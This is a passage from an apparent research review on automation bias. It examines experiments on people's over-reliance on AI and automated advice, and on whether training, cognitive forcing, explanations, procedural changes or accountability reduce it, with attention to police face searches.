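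Romeo and Conti recommend a form of failure-exposure training: guided sessions in which future users see both correct and wrong outputs. They base this mainly on a study of first impressions, which found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. The study supports the idea that examples shape reliance, but it doesn't show whether such sessions work in a real job or how long any effect lasts.

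They are more sceptical about accountability than Goddard is, saying it lacks empirical support. They cite Kupfer and colleagues, who found that stressing responsibility did not make 93 participants check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect, so it leaves the evidence mixed.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants instead showed confirmation bias, tending to accept advice that fitted what they already believed and to resist advice that did not. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies overlook people who express distrust of an AI system and follow it anyway, as radiologists did in another experiment. Both patterns could be real, because people with a firm opinion may use advice to confirm it, while people without one may adopt the advice. An investigator who already suspects someone starts with an opinion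 about who is in a probe image, while an operator who has never seen the person does not.

### Whether unmotivated participants inflate the effect

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined contradictory results in research on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output). They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is unreliable because their list of nine includes one study twice and their later breakdown of the same group totals ten.

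Five of the studies recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts tasks that did not match their work. All seven found automation bias. Another seven had experts do something close to their real job, and only three of those found the bias, with weaker evidence.

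Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may benefit from accepting every recommendation. If Ziadeh and Knoche are right, studies of online workers overstate the danger among professionals.

The pattern fits this explanation, but also others. Experts are more knowledgeable as well as more motivated than online workers, so they may resist wrong advice because they can recognize it. Many of the studies that found the bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than judgements about the present. Counting studies as "found" or "not found" ignores the size of the effect, and a small study of experts can miss a real effect. A better test would give one group of people the same task and pay only some of them for accuracy.

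Professionals also make these errors. All the data in Goddard's pooled estimate came from doctors and nurses doing familiar kinds of work. Low motivation could still raise error rates in online experiments, though an investigator who faces few consequences for a wrong arrest may also lack motivation.

### Whether experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists at different stages of their careers rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

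Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's average mammography experience, shown here with the accuracy figures.

| Group | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced readers | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced readers | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
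| 5 very experienced readers | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even radiologists with more than ten years' experience gave the wrong category in over half the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The difference between 5 and 13 months of experience was small. Experience also seems to have protected only against commission errors. Less experienced readers were more likely to accept a category that was too high, but Romeo and Conti note that omission errors were similar in all three groups.

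The figures do not show how much of the inaccuracy the suggestions caused, because nobody read the mammograms without them. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to classify anyway. Only five readers were very experienced, so the 45.5% is a rough estimate. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have led readers to trust the system more than they would have if it had made early errors. Inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, so the experienced group may have done better because of confidence as much as ability.

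Other studies also found that users became less accurate when the automated advice was wrong. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 30 doctors read heart traces. When the automated diagnosis was wrong, cardiology fellows' accuracy fell from about 85% to 42%, and the other doctors' fell from 86% to 27%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancer, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that automation draws attention away from other evidence.

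The radiologists were specialists reading the kind of image they read at work, so these results weaken the idea that automation bias occurs mainly among bored online workers. However, the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

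### Why no single frequency exists

Published rates of automation bias range from zero to about 80%, and many of them measure different things. A negative consultation rate of 7% is a share of all cases. Dratsch's inexperienced readers gave wrong answers in 80% of cases, but that figure covers only cases with wrong advice and includes mistakes they would have made without it. Goddard's 26% is a relative increase over an unaided group.

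Error rates differ by type of error, even within one field. In a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, the omission rate was 55% and the commission rate was zero. In Skitka's experiments, participants made more commission errors than omission errors. The aircraft simulations differed in what the automation did and how easily people could check it, so neither result is a general rate for pilots.

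A system that errs more often gives people more chances to be misled, but it also makes them more suspicious. Goddard cites research suggesting that once reliability falls to about 70%, people become wary enough to perform better or stop using the system. A laboratory study in which a third of the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate how readily people follow a rare error in a system they have come to trust. It will also overestimate how many errors they make per hundred cases.

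An estimate of how often automation bias occurs is useful only for a particular task, system and group of users. For face searches, researchers would need to know how often the candidate list contains no correct face, how often operators accept a wrong face, and how often similar operators would accept a wrong face without a ranking or score from the software.

### What the reviews leave open about policing

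The reviews contain almost nothing about police work. Goddard's table of research fields has no category for it, and its most recent studies date from 2009. One of Romeo and Conti's 35 studies, by Selten and colleagues, had police participants. In it, 124 officers judged descriptions of burglaries, robberies and stabbings with the help of recommendations, and they showed no automation bias. The officers could judge the advice using their knowledge of such incidents, which is of little use in deciding whether two strangers' faces match.

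Medical image reading is more comparable to face search, because radiologists also make hard visual judgements while seeing a computer's suggestion. But a radiologist accepts or changes one suggestion about one patient, while a face-search operator chooses from a list on which every face may be wrong. Familiarity with the task may also help less than it does in medicine if operators seldom learn whether the matches they confirmed were correct.

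The reviews also provide little evidence about investigators who rely on an operator's confirmation of a match. Most of the experiments tested one person receiving advice directly from a system, and Goddard excluded studies of group decisions.

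## Experiments on training

Few experiments have tested whether training reduces automation bias, and most of them were small. Some researchers told people about the bias or instructed them to check the system. Others let people practise with a system that failed, and several recent medical studies tested doctors or students who had already learned about AI. To show that training works, an experiment needs a comparison group without the training. It also has to count wrong decisions, not just how often people check the system, because people can check more without deciding better.

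### Learning about automation bias

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the clearest success for training. The experiment, which Skitka's NASA report describes in detail, used the flight simulation from the study of 80 undergraduates. This time 144 students flew it, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Like the earlier group, they were warned that the automated aid could fail. Over four flights, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

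Skitka gave the students one of three kinds of training just before they flew. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. The rest learned that they must check and that people tend to over-rely on automated aids. Their training also covered omission and commission errors and how to avoid each.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
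|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must check", plus teaching about automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Students who spent a few minutes learning about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than students who heard only that they could check the instructions, but they still followed more than 40% of the wrong ones.

The same teaching did not reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of their training. This is probably because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, which prompts people to check it, whereas nothing appears when the aid misses an event. To catch those events, the students would have had to keep scanning the gauges while they steered.

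Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, although the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

A further study by Skitka suggests why teaching could reduce commission errors. Seventy other students read about a cockpit emergency in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, knowing how reliable each was. They mostly chose the more reliable source, and on average they did not favour the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and discounted them. If so, the teaching worked by giving people a reason to look. But the written emergency showed students the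 conflict directly, so the study provides little evidence about how people weigh contrary information that they have to find for themselves under pressure.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested training on professional pilots, in an experiment published in 2001, and found no effect. This result accounts for much of the reviewers' pessimism. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so a lecture may have had little to add. Years of work with reliable aids may also have left them with habits that a lecture could not change. If either explanation is right, the students' improvement is a poor guide to how much experienced police staff would gain.

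### Instructions to verify

Ordering users to check seems to do little unless they are given a reason. In Skitka's experiment, students told they must check did not do reliably better than those told they could.

*Check the box!* combined an instruction to verify with a warning that the software could be wrong. Its 93 participants, nearly all of them students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated every applicant's suitability. Each set of ratings contained three deliberate errors, which made two applicants look better than they were and one look worse. The control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. Another group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding.

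The warning increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants' education, abilities and personality, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second job, the warned group spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. Most other measures of checking did not differ reliably between the groups.

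The warned group did not choose better applicants. It picked an average of 4.39 of the five right applicants for each job. The control group averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The task was easy, which left little room for improvement, and the sample may have been too small to detect a small benefit.

Some of the extra effort also went into checking information that could not reveal the dashboard's errors. Participants could discover those errors only on the pages about an applicant's background, but for the second job, the only reliable increase was in the use of the chatbot transcripts. People who spent more time on the background pages tended to choose better, whichever instructions they had read. A course might therefore do more good by teaching people where errors show up than by urging them to check everything.

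The warned group also rated the quality of its decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.72 in the control group. The higher score may partly reflect more checking rather than false confidence, because two of the four questions behind it asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked.

### Practice with a system that fails

Failure-exposure training lets users experience an aid's failures instead of warning them, so the fairest comparison is with people who have only been warned. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey made this comparison with 24 engineering students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, in which valves occasionally leaked or sensors failed. An automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students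 could call up tank levels, gas flows and other readings to check whether the aid was right.

In a four-hour first session, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand so that they could check the aid. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and all of them were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. For the other half, it handled all ten correctly.

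The test followed in the same session, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
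| Acted on the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experience of missed faults made a large difference to omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault in the test. The groups were tiny, with 18% representing two people and one student excluded from the analysis, but the gap was so large that it was unlikely to be due to chance.

By the second fault that the aid missed, the gap between the two groups had almost closed. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. In the simulation, an overlooked fault soon pushed the readings out of their safe range, so people could find out that the aid had missed it. Police operators get no such signal when a search fails to return the right face, so exposure to failures during training is more valuable for them than the second row of figures about missed faults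 suggests.

Practice with missed faults did not make students less likely to act on a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same laboratory in which the failures during practice were wrong diagnoses rather than missed faults. People who had experienced these failures went on to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely while no alarm was showing. Exposure reduced complacency but did not remove it, and there is no clear evidence that it led to fewer wrong repairs.

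In a larger experiment from 2016, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. Some practised with an aid that worked perfectly, some with one that gave wrong diagnoses and some with one that missed faults. A week later they all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had practised with the aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults.

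These experiments consistently show that people learn about the particular failure they encounter. Users seem to judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, which is reasonable because software that misses some faults may still be good at diagnosing the ones it detects. Older research found that distrust of one function spread to others, so this separation may depend on how distinct the functions look to the user.

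Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every main function. For face searches, operators would need practice with candidate lists containing only lookalikes, which can lead to commission errors, and with searches that return nothing even though the person's photograph is in the collection, which can lead to omission errors. If they practiced only with the lookalikes, they might still trust an empty result as much as before.

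### General courses on AI

Many employers offer a general course on how AI works and where it goes wrong. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomized trial with doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

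The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as their usual reference sources. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. The second group's first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate, by an adjusted 18 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the effect in those cases was probably larger than these average differences. If the other three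 cases were unaffected, reasoning scores in the flawed cases fell by about 28 points.

These doctors were evidently still susceptible to flawed advice after twenty hours of training, but the trial does not show whether the training helped. All the participants had taken the course, and the two groups differed only in the advice they received. A test of the course would also need untrained doctors, some given sound advice and some given flawed advice. If flawed advice lowered untrained doctors' scores by 20 points and trained doctors' scores by 14, for example, the course would have prevented a loss of 6 points. Without the untrained doctors, the 14-point gap is consistent with a course that helped, had no effect or even did harm.

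The gap also combines two effects: the harm done by bad advice and the loss of good advice. The doctors given flawed advice were exposed to its errors and also lacked the good advice that the comparison group had. Even a doctor who recognized and ignored every error would have had less help than a doctor in the comparison group. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors in Pakistan, all participants also received training before they were tested. Hospitals can use such trials to learn how trained staff perform with AI, but not how much of that performance is due to the training.

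AI also had mixed effects on medical students' diagnoses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 students who had heard a lecture on AI's limitations, comparing their diagnostic accuracy before and after they used it. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. The paper interprets this as a sign that students could not reliably tell good influence from bad. The ratings are weak evidence for that, since students may have been reporting only that the AI had changed their minds. Because there was no comparison group that had missed the lecture, the study cannot show whether the lecture reduced the number of students whose accuracy worsened.

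### Considering both answers first

Another approach is to give people a short exercise immediately before they judge the AI's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people recruited online. Each question had two possible answers and required specialist knowledge that most participants lacked. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. All participants could discuss each question with the model before giving a final answer. Half first had to read the model's arguments for both answers, because earlier psychological research had found that considering the opposite view weakens people's attachment to their first opinion.

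The exercise improved accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong but brought no overall advantage. This may be partly because only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, so an improvement of 8 points on those questions would raise the total by just 2 points, which could easily go undetected in a study of this size. Some people may also have abandoned a right answer because of the arguments for the wrong one. A supervisor who cares mainly about rare, serious errors might accept that trade-off, but the exercise would not help one who needs the most correct answers overall.

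People repeated the exercise for each question, so it is closer to a change of procedure than to a course. They don't have to remember a lesson, but they have more to read in every case. The exercise would also be hard to use in a face search, where the alternative to a candidate is usually an unknown person rather than a second answer that someone could argue for.

### When checking does not prevent errors

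The table shows what each kind of training changed. It omits the medical studies because they had no untrained group. A dash means the experiment did not measure that outcome separately.

| Training | Comparison | Checking | Wrong advice followed | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching about automation bias, students | "You can check" | – | Fewer | No change |
| Instruction to verify, students | "You can check" | – | No reliable change | No change |
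| Warning about errors, mock recruiters | Basic instructions | More on some measures | No improvement in choices | – |
| Practice with missed faults | Warning only | More between alarms | No change | Fewer at the first failure |
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | Warning only | More after alarms | No clear reduction | – |

Skitka's students made fewer commission errors after a short explanation, whereas about three-quarters of Bahner's students acted on a wrong diagnosis despite a warning and hours of practice. The difficulty of checking the advice probably explains much of this difference. Skitka's students could detect a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge or the map on the same screen. Bahner's had to call up several readings, each of which disappeared after ten seconds, and work out whether together they fitted the diagnosis. Lyell and Coiera's theory of verification complexity would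 predict this pattern. It also suggests that a warning may be enough where a single record, such as a prison log, can settle the matter, but not where users have to compare two poor photographs.

A lack of checking helps explain the errors in Bahner's study. Students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, compared with 49% among those who later accepted it. Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check just beforehand.

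About a fifth of them, however, had called up every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong and followed it anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the strong form of automation bias, although only three or four students showed it here. They may have misread the figures, or read them correctly and trusted the aid more. Telling such people to check would not help, because they had already done so. They would need practice in interpreting the evidence and in deciding against the system when the evidence contradicts it.

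In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers written by GPT-4 and then searched online to verify them. Half the participants also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. This may be because people look for pages that agree with what they have just read. A trainer who judged a course by how much research people did, or by how sure they felt afterwards, would have mistaken this result for success.

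Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so this does not prove that the conversation misled them. Recchia and colleagues think the earlier success came partly from people answering the questions they already knew and leaving the others to the model. That strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which the person knows better. Courses that rely on people's general knowledge to catch errors will face the same difficulty, unless they also give people a source of information that the system lacks.

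### How long the effect lasts

Hardly any of this research measured lasting effects. Skitka's students, Bahner's engineers and the mock recruiters all took their test in the same session as the training. Only the 2016 experiment included a delay, which lasted a week. These experiments therefore don't show whether a police force can train an operator once and rely on the lesson for years.

Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that the effect of training will fade as uneventful cases accumulate. The effect of a warning is especially likely to fade, because learners have only been told that the system fails, and their daily experience suggests otherwise. People who have seen it fail can at least remember that it does.

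The experiments give only hints about how quickly users start to check less when an aid keeps being right. The students in Bahner's experiment showed no measurable decline in checking over the first nine faults, all of which the aid handled correctly. Those who had seen the aid fail during practice still called up about a third more readings than the others. This is mildly encouraging, but nine faults in little more than an hour is a short run compared with everyday office use.

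In the 2016 experiment, different kinds of practice led to different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. The effect of the practice may have worn off, or the groups' trust may have converged because they all met the same failures during the test. To find out which, researchers would have to let trained people work for weeks with a system that was almost always right, and then measure what they did when it erred.

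*Check the box!* recommends repeating warnings regularly. It also suggests inserting deliberate errors into the software and pointing them out to users who overlook them. Failure-exposure training would then be part of the job rather than a single event, and staff would get feedback that they often do not get from real errors. The experiment did not test this suggestion. In police work, the errors would have to be placed in practice searches that staff could not easily tell from real ones, with safeguards to stop a planted match from reaching an investigation.

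### Whether trained people reject good advice

Few of the experiments looked for under-reliance. In the training experiment, Skitka reported the errors students made when the aid failed, but not how often they ignored its correct instructions. Bahner and colleagues measured checking, missed faults and responses to one wrong diagnosis, but did not report whether anyone rejected a correct one. The most visible drawback in their experiment was the extra time and attention that checking took.

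The experiment with mock recruiters is a better test of under-reliance, because the recruiters' score would have dropped if the warning had led them to discard applicants whom the dashboard had rated correctly. The score did not drop for either job by more than chance could explain, so there was no sign of under-reliance. The lack of an overall gain in Recchia's experiment does not rule out some harm on the questions that the model had answered correctly.

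The risk grows as systems improve. Suppose that a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *r*. Someone who always follows it is also right with probability *r*. After training, that person rejects a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *q* of the right ones, and gives the opposite answer each time. Training then raises accuracy only if

(1 − *r*) × *w* > *r* × *q*.

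To reject more wrong answers than right ones, a trained person using a system that is right 75% of the time must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the system is right 98% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely. General suspicion cannot achieve this, because it makes people more likely to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

The calculation treats accepting a wrong match and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which they seldom are in police work. If accepting a wrong match did ten times as much harm, an operator using the 98% system would need to be only about five times as likely to reject wrong matches as right ones.

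## Experiments on displays, procedures and accountability

Training works only if people later remember to check the system's advice. A change to the display or the procedure can prompt them in every case, and experimenters have tested several such changes. Some of these changes slow users down, annoy them or lead them to reject good advice.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a user's quick acceptance of advice and makes them think about the case. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In one version for decision support systems, users record their own judgement before they see the system's. They can then compare the two judgements, and a disagreement shows them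 that at least one is wrong.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants answered first and could then change their answer, some waited 30 seconds for the advice, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

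| Measure | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably, so having people record their own judgement first may work no better than making them wait briefly.

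The score across all meals barely changed. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 67% with cognitive forcing. These rough estimates suggest that with cognitive forcing, people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. One possible reason is that people defend an answer once they have committed to it. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's advice, when moving halfway would generally have been sensible. The pathologists in their own study, however, moved about halfway.

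Users rated the systems with cognitive forcing as more complex than those that showed advice at once (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). *To Trust or to Think* also concludes that the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking. That holds for the complete answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's score from 2% to 11%, and everyone else's from 3% to 6%. But in picking the ingredient, the two groups improved about equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The people who enjoyed hard thinking were also the ones who liked and trusted the systems less with cognitive forcing.

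Users' dislike of the procedure may be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes. A 30-second wait on each of the roughly 25,000 face searches that UK police run every month would add up to about 208 hours a month. Recording a careful judgement would take longer.

Other trials have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy hard thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can even make automation bias worse. By contrast, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports a 2026 trial with 214 people who wrote with an AI's help. The most effective design directed people to the assumptions behind the AI's plan, which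 reduced over-reliance without adding to their mental load. Pointing people to what they should question may therefore help more than slowing them down.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often add explanations so that users can spot faulty reasoning, but this seems to work only when the explanation makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits Lyell and Coiera's theory of verification complexity. For example, an investigator can look up a prison record named in an explanation, but has nothing to look up if the explanation says that the software gave most weight to the area around the eyes.

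Showing users part of a solution and leaving them to work out the rest is a compromise between an explanation and cognitive forcing. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions. A complete solution gives the user more steps in which to notice a mistake.

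Explanations can also make a system more persuasive. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their judgements after seeing an AI's answers, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

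People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. After the statistical model accounted for these attitudes, transparency was associated with fewer negative consultations (−0.26). The associations through trust and responsibility totalled +0.43, so the net association was +0.17.

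These figures are better evidence about people's impressions than about explanations. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and making negative consultations was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. They could not assign who found the AI transparent, and some people may rate it as transparent, trust it and follow it simply because they have a high opinion of AI.

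A confidence score can help users see which advice most needs checking, but only if the score is usually lower when the system is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, some participants saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, along with the usual explanation. They did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Goddard's review included one study with more favourable results, so the evidence is thin and mixed. Hiding the scores would prevent a high score from making a wrong answer more convincing, but users would also lose the warning that a low score gives.

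### When rejecting advice takes extra effort

A procedure can unintentionally discourage users from checking suggestions. Many systems let users accept a suggestion with one click but require more work to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this extra work in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it.

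Each participant judged ten suggestions, and Beck and colleagues scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. People who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The researchers emphasize the missed errors in their summary, but having to type corrections did not make people less accurate overall.

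Two measures from signal detection theory, which *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses to compare AI displays, help to explain this result. Sensitivity is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they respond. For someone checking advice, let *H* be the share of wrong suggestions they reject and *F* the share of right suggestions they reject. Then

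sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and criterion = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)],

where *Z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that someone rejects 60% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones, and that after a change of procedure they reject 50% and 14%. Their sensitivity stays at about 1.1, while their criterion rises from 0.29 to 0.54. They have become more reluctant to reject suggestions but no worse at telling right from wrong.

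Having to type a correction seems to have had much the same effect. If accepting a wrong face match is worse than rejecting a right one, a form required only after a rejection pushes operators toward the worse error, even if their total score stays the same. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. Matschak and colleagues propose adding the extra work to acceptance instead, by asking users to justify it. Neither team tested its proposal.

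A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate overall than sceptics, though sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But sceptical participants may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not measure, so training staff to be more sceptical would not necessarily make them more accurate.

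Participants' accuracy varied far more with the kind of error than with the procedure. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had apparently miscopied a number and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Training in the task might give participants that understanding, but an easier form would not.

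The experiment also tested whether early failures make people more careful. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the other seven. The result is only weak evidence against failure-exposure training, because participants apparently received no feedback on their first answers and may not have noticed the errors. Bahner and colleagues, by contrast, made sure their students noticed when the aid failed.

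### Accountability and pay

People who expect to defend a decision have a reason to look at the evidence more carefully. *Check the box!* reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in a flight simulation study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

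Results with professional pilots are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so responsible for safety that an experimenter can add little to that feeling. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that people who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This does not show that accountability caused the difference, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

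How an employer creates accountability probably matters too. The written reminder of responsibility in *Check the box!* may have failed because the mock recruiters did not expect anyone to question them. A supervisor who regularly asks staff to explain individual decisions might have more effect, but these reviews would take up staff and supervisor time. They could also lead staff to defer to the software more, if following it were easier to defend than overruling it. The experiments offer little evidence on this because they counted total errors without separating out the cases where accountable people rejected good advice.

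Paying for accuracy is another way to motivate people. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. This was a partial test of Ziadeh and Knoche's suspicion about unmotivated online participants. The offer did not improve accuracy, but the bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it. A larger bonus, or one that more people could expect to win, might still work, though money could not have helped participants who did not understand the reporting rules.

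### Training and design together

No published trial appears to compare a full training course with a change to the display, or to test whether the two work better together. The closest is Skitka's experiment with 144 students. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors, but changing the procedure by adding a partner did not.

*Check the box!* varied the display as well as the written instructions. Some of the mock recruiters saw highly condensed data about the applicants, and others saw more detail. Those with the condensed data spent less time on the page that displayed it, perhaps only because there was less to read. The paper recommends warning users about errors and giving them less condensed data. However, the experiment divided 93 people among six combinations of instructions and display, and about 15 people per combination is too few to show whether the two measures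 reinforce each other.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, either without AI or with one of four AI displays. One display let them explore the evidence but gave no recommendation. Everyone first practised with feedback, so the experiment cannot show what that training contributed.

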